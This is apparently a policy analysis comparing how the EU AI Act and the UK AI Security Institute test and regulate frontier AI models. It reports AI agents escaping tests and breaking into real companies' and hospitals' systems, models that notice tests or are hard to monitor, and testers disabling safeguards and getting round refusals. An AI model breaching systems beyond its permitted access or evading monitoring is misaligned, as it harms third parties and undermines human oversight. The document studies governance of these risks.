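The Act's text mostly suggests that the European Commission cannot test a model before its release. The Commission evaluates general-purpose models under Article 92, which relies on the definition in Article 3(63). That definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Act also exempts research, testing and development before release more generally, though not tests in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* points out. On this reading, the Commission cannot evaluate an unreleased model as long as the developer tests it in a closed environment.

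In the summer of 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents. Some legal experts hold that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the rules during the test phase, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* relays the official's view from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

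The exception for real-world tests gives the official some support, since a model that is attacking a real company is no longer in a closed environment. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial that someone runs to gather data about a system, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well. An escape also doesn't count as placing a model on the market, which means supplying it as part of a business. The lawyers' objection is therefore strong for an unreleased model but much weaker for one already on the market, because the exemption covers only activity before release.

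*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives an even broader reading, under which the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act doesn't clearly give it a general power to do so. Some points support this reading. A provider may have to notify the Commission of a model while it is still in training, Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, and an interim measure can stop a model from being made available. However, "making available" in the Act includes any later supply, so such an order could concern a model that is already on sale. An implementing regulation also cannot widen the law it implements.

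The Commission's power to test a model is less certain when a company uses the model only internally. The rule that internal use does not exempt a model with systemic risk comes from the Act's preamble, which supports the Commission's position but is not binding in itself. A developer that has its strongest model write the company's software is arguably using it for ordinary business, not just researching it. The Act also treats a system as "put into service" when a company supplies it for its own use, but only if that use is in the EU. A developer whose staff used the model only in California could therefore argue that it had neither put the model into service in Europe nor placed it on the market there.

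### What did the Commission ask in August 2026?

The Commission first used its powers in the week of 24 August 2026, when it sent AI companies requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed this in an interview on 26 August (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The requests probably went out on Monday 24 August, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in their dealings with the AI Office. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

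Accounts also differ on what "more than 30" companies had to answer questions about. Euractiv and Mondaq link the number only to copyright. But on 1 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the total covered two subjects, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) identifies as copyright and model safety and security. In October Virkkunen said about 10 companies had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. These rounded figures fit a combined total of just over 30.

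The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to a report by the German news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). She had told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

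The safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission sent the questions with guidance on how outside evaluations should work. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

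Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, but the recipients still had a legal duty to answer. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request to a company that didn't reply, and could fine it if it still didn't answer. Article 101 doesn't mention a second request, so the Commission seems to be choosing to send one before a fine rather than being required to.

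The companies replied, and the AI Office was still analysing their answers in early November. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Virkkunen revealed in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

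In November, Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as something the Commission could open later, so some press reports in October were premature in describing the requests as an investigation. The Commission had not announced any infringement or fine by early December.

### Has the Commission tested a model yet?

There is no public record of an Article 92 evaluation as of early December 2026. The Commission could have begun one quietly, since the article does not require an announcement.

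ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is also examining OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA*. It received Astra about a week after the launch and Mythos 5 only in September. This access is more likely to be voluntary than a use of the AI Act's new powers. Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before those powers took effect in August. TecnoAndroid presents the examination as one of the first uses of the powers and cites Article 55, but that article sets out providers' duties and gives regulators no right of access.

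The AI Office is still working out how to run embedded evaluations, the deepest form of evaluation, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period. It asked experts for proposals in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated 27 November. The open questions include what evaluators should see, how long they should stay and what they may publish. The office will discuss these at a workshop in January 2027. It already has the legal power to demand employee-level access, so the delay comes from practical questions.

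### How firmly should the Commission enforce the Act?

Since August 2025 the AI Office has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, which the European Commission describes as "a first tool of choice". The Commission intends to use its formal powers if dialogue is not enough.

Shortly before those powers took effect, the research organisation SaferAI and other groups urged the Commission in an open letter to use them "with confidence and resolve". SaferAI's Chloé Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to "set the tone for years". She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks, and not to wait for a major incident. In November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and other signatories asked EU leaders to back the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and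 removal from the market. They also argued that the EU must be able to verify providers' claims about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties currently depend on the companies' own declarations.

Through dialogue, a small office can settle simple misunderstandings without lawyers, and a company's engineers may discuss a weakness more openly if they don't expect each answer to become evidence in a case. But the Commission had been talking to the leading providers for a year when the summer's incidents occurred, and Virkkunen admitted that it learned of some of the incidents from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

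That last point weakens the case for relying on dialogue, but it also shows the limits of fines, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, however large the penalty. An evaluation could uncover such behaviour, but the Commission has apparently not used its power to conduct one. Fines are better suited to a provider that withholds information or skips the required tests, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic did either. The critics therefore have a stronger case for early evaluations than for early fines.

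American pressure makes firm enforcement riskier. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Fortune (2026) noted that large EU fines had already angered him. Most leading AI developers are American, so a large fine under the AI Act would probably hit a US company and could provoke trade retaliation. The Commission therefore has a reason to be cautious, but there is no direct evidence that the pressure has changed how it handles AI cases, and it did send formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

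US politics may also be shifting. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, and that the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI. According to Virkkunen, several US states are also investigating the summer's incidents, which would make it harder to portray European questions about them as an attack on American business.

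## On what terms does the UK test models?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by agreement with their developers, and no statute entitles it to access. It neither approves nor bans models, so a developer can release one after a poor result or without showing it to AISI. In the autumn of 2026 it emerged that the developer's consent may not be enough to give AISI access, because the US government can intervene.

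The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described the weaknesses of this arrangement in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Because companies cooperate by choice, they can launch a model that AISI has never seen, keep an incident to themselves, or do nothing when AISI disputes that a model is safe. If AISI found that a new model could take over a bank's network and judged its safeguards too weak, it could warn the developer, the National Cyber Security Centre and the prime minister, but the developer could still launch the model. In a speech on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, could only appeal to developers: "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system", as ITPro quoted him.

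### The agreements and what each side gains

Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was getting early access to the main recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The public knows much less about the terms. On its website, AISI describes "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches and says it supports their safety decisions. It doesn't say there how long before a launch companies must provide a model, which versions testers receive, or whether a company can object to publication.

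The extent of AISI's access is also in some doubt. The Star reported that AISI's researchers get no information about how the top models are trained and created. This could be consistent with AISI's own description if companies explain their safety procedures but withhold their training data and methods.

The arrangement gains the government time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it withheld from the public for fear that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. Without access, British officials would have had to rely on Anthropic's description, because independent researchers couldn't try the model either.

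Developers can stop cooperating with AISI without breaking any law, so they give up little by taking part. They get a demanding check from people they could not easily hire, since some of AISI's staff come from the intelligence agencies. They can also mention the government's tests when defending a release. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, says companies report back on their fixes.

### From a model's arrival to the report

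A pre-deployment test starts when the developer gives AISI access to an unreleased model. AISI has announced no minimum testing period, so the time available depends on how long before launch the developer gives access. AISI has to build tests such as Zero Energy months beforehand, but it can run tests quickly. Over four days in July 2026, it completed 122 runs of cyber tests on two models. Late access is therefore more likely to leave testers without time to repeat runs, improve prompts and follow up unexpected results than to prevent testing altogether.

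The testers need the model both with its safeguards, for red-teaming, and without them, to measure its abilities. In the July tests, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for signs of an attack. Customers can't normally switch off these classifiers, so AISI needs the developer's help for these tests even when anyone can buy the model.

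A model trained to refuse some requests will still refuse them after a classifier is turned off. To avoid these refusals, the developer can supply a version trained to answer everything, or the testers can look for prompts that get round them. Looking for prompts takes up testing time, and when an attempt fails, the testers may not know whether the model lacks the skill or is still refusing.

AISI also needs the model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace, to answer some questions, such as whether models recognise a test and change their behaviour. A model might remark in its trace that the network looks artificial but not mention this in its final answer. Developers don't always show customers the full trace, so AISI again depends on what each developer is willing to provide. AISI does not say on its website which developers share traces.

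AISI gives its findings to the developer and sometimes to officials elsewhere in government. The developer decides what to fix and whether to release the model. AISI publishes only some of its findings, and the government has not explained who decides when a developer objects to publication. Some secrecy is necessary because a full account of how to break a safeguard would help people misuse the model. But secrecy can also spare a company embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies to an unpublished report.

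### The access dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved partners only. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the company had let American testing bodies examine the model but not AISI, which had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The company added that it was working with the US government to extend access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model. He also confirmed that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so AISI still had access to at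 least one American developer's models.

Anthropic's reasons are less certain. It gave AISI no explanation, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit. Unnamed British officials cited by the Financial Times saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. But Anthropic may not have had a free choice. Bloomberg also reported that the US government had blocked the company earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

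On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) identifies Politico's sources as a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September. The account is credible because officials of both governments gave it, though they all spoke anonymously. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

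The American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, US testers probably examined GPT-6 Astra first, and AISI tested it after them but before its release. An American review therefore doesn't have to prevent AISI from testing a model before launch, but it reduces the time available, and a long review could leave none.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. The next day, Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The government's announcement said the evaluation followed work with developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain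 steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The Telegraph attributed the reversal to Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles, where ministers were able to talk to technology executives.

The minister confirmed less than the headlines suggested, because Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The government also did not list all the other models under test, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express noted that ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond that model. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

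*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI regained access after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph articles, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. Neither government has said when the request began or ended, and AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September.

OpenAI has clearly continued to cooperate, since the Zero Energy test included its newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The Straits Times reported that AISI planned further tests with other companies' models. It is less clear whether Anthropic is still cooperating, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI risks on 28 November.

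Delays could also start on the American side. The Associated Press reported in November that the US government's testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (Broadband Breakfast, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Two unnamed former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's managers to report informally to one of its offices. If this small centre has to finish its review before AISI can begin, its staffing problems will affect British tests too.

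### Proposals for a legal duty

The British government's main argument for voluntary testing is that companies give earlier and deeper access out of trust than they would under compulsion. A company under a legal duty has reason to let its lawyers decide what to hand over, and they may advise giving only what the law requires. If the company expects help instead of a fine, its engineers can show testers an unfinished model and discuss a weakness they don't yet understand.

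The government has never ruled out legislation, however. Narayan told Parliament in July that it could eventually form part of the government's approach, and he kept that option open in August after AI agents had reached real systems during cyber tests. In early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Later that month Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. On 8 October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

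The government took the first concrete step on 19 October, when it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment aims to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. More detailed rules and a consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

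Commentators disagree about how much power the amendment would give the state. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warned that ministers could use it to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products and punish those that refuse. She thought that if an energy company used an American model, the model's developer could come under the Bill as a critical supplier. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thought the amendment was too weak. He described it as a power to gather information once a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent has caused an incident. Reporting of near misses would remain voluntary. When MPs debated the Bill in late November, Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

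Neither reading gives AISI what it lacked in September. A power triggered by an incident comes too late for a pre-deployment test. Smith's supplier route applies only if an essential service already uses the developer's technology, which would rarely be true of an unreleased model. The route could cover a developer because of its older products, but whether ministers could then demand access to its next model would depend on the detailed rules.

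The business committee wants to go much further. In November it called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and for a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it.

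A separate regulator would partly answer the government's argument about trust. AISI's scientists could keep working with developers and advise the regulator, which would make the decisions. But a developer that expected AISI to pass on a damaging result would have the same reason to be cautious as if AISI could impose the penalty itself.

eWeek raised a question that any such law would have to settle, namely whether the duty covers only the underlying model or also the agent that a company builds from it. An agent has tools, passwords and permission to act on other computers. A model might pass its test in June and become far more dangerous in September, when the developer connects it to a customer's network.

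Burnham has moved partly towards the critics. Ahead of a parliamentary committee appearance on 30 November, he acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). His main proposal is still the G20 agreement he calls the "Manchester Compact". Among other things, it could have independent experts check that developers are managing the risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and has asked companies to be transparent, offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

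The compact is still vague. In December, unnamed officials and industry figures told Politico that the government was caught between an American administration that resists international regulation and increasingly grim warnings from the AI companies. Few people knew what form the agreement would take, according to a Greek summary of the analysis, enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. By early December the government had not announced a bill to give AISI the right to test models before release.

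### Could a British law have changed the outcome?

AISI would probably not have gained access to Mythos 5.1 even if British law had required developers to provide it. Most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, as the business committee acknowledged. Parliament could address this by making access a condition of selling a model in Britain, much as the EU's duties depend on placing a model on its market. But Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone in Britain, so that condition would not have applied.

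A law could have had more effect on models that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to sell to British customers. If it had required the companies to let AISI test these models first, they would have had a reason to resist the White House's request, or at least to ask for an exception. Much would have depended on how firm the request was. Politico described it as a request, whereas Bloomberg later described a policy requiring White House approval. If the US government had issued a binding order, the companies could have obeyed both governments only by delaying the models' release in Britain.

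Such delays would hurt Britain as well as the companies. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. She blames regulation, but the UK had no general AI law when its delays occurred, so other rules or commercial reasons must explain at least some of them. The figures therefore can't show how many more delays a testing law would cause. Even a few could matter to British companies that need the newest models to find flaws in their software before attackers do.

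The dispute weakens the argument from trust but does not refute it. Trust between AISI and the developers had given AISI unusually early access to models, including the first Mythos model, and OpenAI still lets AISI test its models with the safeguards off. But good relations with Anthropic did not get AISI the later version, and by all accounts the wider problem was settled only through talks with the American government. The voluntary system therefore depends on that government's goodwill as well as the companies'. A British law would not remove that dependence for a model that stays in America, but for models on the British market it could require incident reports and let a regulator act on a bad test result.

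Google DeepMind may be a partial exception because its headquarters are in London. The UK could enforce a law against DeepMind's staff and offices more easily than against Anthropic's in San Francisco. But DeepMind's parent company is American, so the US government could still pressure it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest instead making AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of private evaluators, partly through Inspect, its free testing software, which other national institutes already use. It could also specialise in neglected research, such as ways to trace what an AI agent has done and who is responsible for it. AISI doesn't need a developer's permission for much of this work, or to test the open-weight models that Chinese companies increasingly release for anyone to download. However, AISI can't download such a model until everyone else can,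 and by then the developer can't take it back.

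## How would the same model fare under the two systems?

Suppose an American developer begins training a model in January 2027. The training will take 2 × 10^26 operations, twenty times the EU threshold, and the company plans to launch the model in the EU and the UK in June. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice. In April its engineers test the model on a simulated corporate network, and the model completes an attack without human help.

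The developer could still legally launch this model in both places, because neither system bans a model just for having a particular ability. In the EU, however, the developer would first have to judge the risk acceptable under its own framework and explain why to the AI Office.

### From training to release

The developer knows from its computing budget that the model will cross the threshold, so it has to notify the Commission within two weeks, probably before training starts. The Commission can then ask for information. In Britain the developer has nothing to file. In a letter quoted by ITPro, AISI's director describes "daily conversation" with companies, so AISI may hear about the model anyway, but that depends on what the developer chooses to mention.

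In March the company's own programmers start using the model, and in April it passes the attack test. The Code requires the company to assess this risk and protect the model against theft. But a worrying test result is not a serious incident, so no reporting deadline applies. Unless the AI Office asks earlier, it would normally learn of the result from the Model Report in June.

British officials have no right to the result either, though they might get it sooner if the developer wants their help. Microsoft's agreement with AISI, for example, covers joint research on how to evaluate high-risk abilities and the safeguards against them, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

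In May the developer must bring in outside evaluators, because a model with a new attack ability can't count as "similarly safe". Virkkunen told journalists that the AI Act itself requires outside experts for very capable models, ECO reported. But Article 55 doesn't mention them, so a developer that had not signed the Code could dispute that requirement. The Commission can discuss the tests with the company, but its right to run its own tests on an unreleased model is doubtful.

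AISI would ask for the model at this point, both with and without its safeguards. If the developer agrees, and the US government doesn't insist on a long review first, AISI can repeat the attack on its own simulated networks and try to break the safeguards. Its findings might also reach Brussels, since the Model Report must include any available reports from outside evaluators. This would happen only if AISI had acted as an outside evaluator and let the developer share its report.

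Suppose the developer considers its safeguards adequate, but AISI breaks them in an afternoon. In Britain, the developer can still launch the model despite AISI's warnings.

In the EU, the Commission can evaluate the model once it is on sale, even if it does not suspect a breach. If the evaluation raises a serious concern, the Commission can request stronger safeguards. An emergency ban would be harder to justify because it requires a prima facie infringement, and there may not be one if the developer has carefully followed the Code. The model could therefore stay on sale while the Commission tests it.

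### When something goes wrong

In September, an agent that a customer built on the model breaks into the systems of a logistics firm in Rotterdam and a hospital in Leeds. Once the developer knows that its model was involved, it has five days to send the AI Office a first report on the Rotterdam break-in, or two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

The AI Office can also hear about the attack from others. According to Mätzler, it has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on another company's model. The customer could use the reporting channel. These channels matter because developers' reports have left gaps. Virkkunen said OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as required, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture.

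The legal position would be less clear if the agent had escaped from the developer's own test before release. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The Commission may soon have to defend its reading of the Act. It plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument would focus on the precautions the companies should have taken rather than the escapes themselves, although the companies could reply that the research exemption covers those precautions too. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that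 the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

No British AI law would require the developer to report the Leeds attack. The hospital would have to tell the Information Commissioner's Office about a serious breach of patients' data, but it might not know which model the attacker had used. According to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, the government will also examine how to support the people affected as part of its promised work on AI-agent incidents. The pending amendment to the cyber security bill could eventually let officials demand information after a similar attack.

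### If the developer refuses access

If the developer launched in June but refused to let the AI Office evaluate the model, it would risk a fine. But a fine would not give the Commission the evaluation it needs before it can request measures against a systemic risk.

The AI Office could buy ordinary access and test the public version. The Commission could also request that the developer restrict or withdraw the model, since Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation first. The developer could avoid the dispute by not offering the model in the EU, but it would lose customers there.

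In Britain, a developer that refuses faces no legal consequence. AISI could buy the product and attack its safeguards, but it couldn't switch them off. It could also tell Parliament about the refusal, leaving the developer to explain itself in public. That puts some pressure on companies that advertise their commitment to safety, but much less on others.

### If the model stays inside the company

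The developer might instead cancel the launch and let only its own staff use the model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the AI Act, though the Commission's case would be weaker if all the users were in California.

Even if the Act applies, the Commission may not know what the model can do. There would be no launch to draw attention to it, and the developer might argue that it doesn't have to submit a Model Report. An employee could use the whistleblower tool, but the Commission can't count on that.

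A model kept in-house can still have effects outside the company. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cyber test, after finding information online and guessing login details.

AISI could test the internal model whether or not it counted as being on the market, because AISI's access depends only on the developer's consent. But a developer that isn't launching the model has less to gain from inviting AISI to test it.

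### If anyone can download the model

In the last variation, the developer publishes the model's weights in June. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the EU's duties. The April test result also becomes much harder to justify under the developer's framework. A criminal can download the model, retrain it to remove its refusals and run it without monitoring, so safeguards that might be adequate for a paid service offer little protection.

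After the developer publishes the weights, the Commission could fine it for a breach and request that it stop distributing them, but thousands of copies might already exist. The best time to prevent harm is therefore before release, when the Commission's right to test is weakest.

AISI could download the model too and remove the safeguards itself. But unless the developer had also invited it to test in May, its findings could help only with defence, for instance by showing hospitals which weaknesses to fix.

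### The two systems side by side

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | AI Act; the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance | No statutory right of access; voluntary agreements |
| **Which models** | General-purpose models on the EU market; testing duties only for those with systemic risk | Models that developers share, plus any that AISI can buy or download |
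| **Who tests** | The developer and, under the Code, usually outside evaluators; the AI Office or its appointed experts may also test | AISI, alongside the developer's own tests |
| **When** | The developer tests before and after release; the Commission can test after release, but its power to do so earlier is disputed | Often before release, if the developer agrees; also afterwards |
| **Depth of access** | Up to everything the developer's employees have, if the evaluation justifies it | Whatever the developer grants, sometimes including a model without safeguards |
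| **Consequences of a bad result** | The developer must reduce any risk it finds unacceptable or hold back the model; the Commission can seek changes or withdrawal and fine breaches | The developer decides what to do; AISI can warn it and the government |
| **What the public sees** | Sometimes a summary of the Model Report; the Commission need not announce an evaluation | The findings that AISI publishes |

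### Does a finding matter if nobody can enforce it?

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied the laws, guidance and draft bills of places, including the EU and the UK, that have no frontier developer of their own but influence how others' models are used. They found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI. Only six were in binding law, and just two of those, Article 55 of the AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law, imposed an evaluation duty on the company that built the model.

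Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions had a public evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office could act on what it found. The paper concludes that, in the UK and Japan, "where the state performs the evaluation, no enforcement chain exists". AISI can find a dangerous ability, but no British authority can use that finding to make the developer change the model.

This accurately describes AISI's legal position, but it is too broad as a general rule because the European Commission can also perform evaluations. The paper itself treats the AI Office as an exception, but that exception was still untested because the paper's data end on 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission's powers took effect.

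Developers sometimes change their products after voluntary tests. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had redesigned part of its safeguards after British and American government testers found a way around them. Schwab and colleagues examined legal and policy documents, so their method could not measure this influence.

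But these are relatively easy cases, because a company usually wants to fix a weakness in its safeguards and may be able to do so without delaying its launch. None of these accounts describes a developer cancelling a profitable release because AISI objected. The power AISI lacks would matter most in a dispute like that, and voluntary fixes are little guide to how such a dispute would end.

A government can also influence a company without an AI law. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", even though it isn't binding. The White House reportedly got two American developers to hold back models from AISI just by asking. Britain has less influence over companies whose headquarters, staff and main regulators are abroad.

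The EU has so far shown that legal powers help it obtain information, but not that they make models safer. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin reported, citing Euronews. In the same position, AISI could only have asked the companies to volunteer more.

### What can each system do that the other cannot?

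The EU can act against a developer that refuses to cooperate, as long as the company wants to sell in Europe. It can require incident reports, demand the model's weights and seek to have the model taken off the market. Britain has no comparable powers over general-purpose models. Parliament would have to legislate to create them, because AISI can't acquire them by negotiating better agreements.

If the developer agrees, AISI can test an unreleased model without first establishing that a law applies to it, even when the developer has no plans to sell the model in Britain. The Commission has no clear power to demand the same access, but it could ask. Anthropic's offer of Mythos to ENISA suggests that some developers would agree.

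The EU could therefore adopt much of the British approach without a new law, but Britain would need one to adopt the European approach. But developers may be less willing to show an unfinished model to the AI Office than to AISI, because the Commission could later fine them based on what the office learned.

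## What kinds of tests are used, and how do they work?

Developers, AISI and the AI Office's contractors all use the same few kinds of test. Some test the model alone by giving it questions, practical tasks or a simulated network to attack. Others measure how much a model helps or persuades real people. Red-teamers try to get past the model's safeguards, and propensity tests record what a model does when it has a chance to misbehave.

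### Which risks do the tests cover?

The table below matches the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice with AISI's work.

| Risk named in the Code | AISI's research | Main types of test |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemistry and biology | Question sets, long tasks, controlled trials, red-teaming |
| Cyber offence | Cyber misuse | Long tasks, cyber ranges, controlled trials, red-teaming |
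| Loss of control | Alignment and control | Tests of tendency, long tasks |
| Harmful manipulation | "Human influence" | Persuasion experiments, tests of tendency |

AISI's list of published posts does not mention radiological or nuclear weapons, though the institute may study them in private. It does include work on fraud and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which are not among the Code's four risks.

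### Expert question sets

A question set consists of hundreds of questions with known answers, written by experts. A biologist might ask why a laboratory procedure failed. A program gives the questions to the model and grades its answers. The score is the share of correct answers, often reported next to the share that human experts get right. A very low score is good evidence that a model can't guide a beginner through difficult work. A high score is weaker evidence that it can, because a model that can explain a procedure may still be unable to guide somebody through it in the laboratory.

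Wording can change a test's result. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) scored how safely 18 models responded to 1,188 items from 19 public test sets. For each item, the models received the original, four variations, and a longer scenario with invented documents and an earlier conversation. Counting only the worst response to each item, instead of averaging the responses, lowered the models' scores by 14 to 37 points.

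Part of the gap between the lowest and average scores is unavoidable, because the lowest of several varying scores is always below their average. Rewriting the questions also changed what some of them tested. A reviewer compared a sample with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, with the lowest share among questions on manipulation. Even so, a developer that publishes only an average can hide the version of a question that its model handles badly.

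### Long tasks with tools

Long tasks test whether a model can do the work itself. The tester gives an agent a goal, a computer with tools such as a command line, and a limit on time or computing power. In October 2026, for example, AISI reported on whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. Some biological AI tools, such as the larger ESM3 models, are available only through a filtered service, and the filter protects the public less if a user can have an agent build a substitute.

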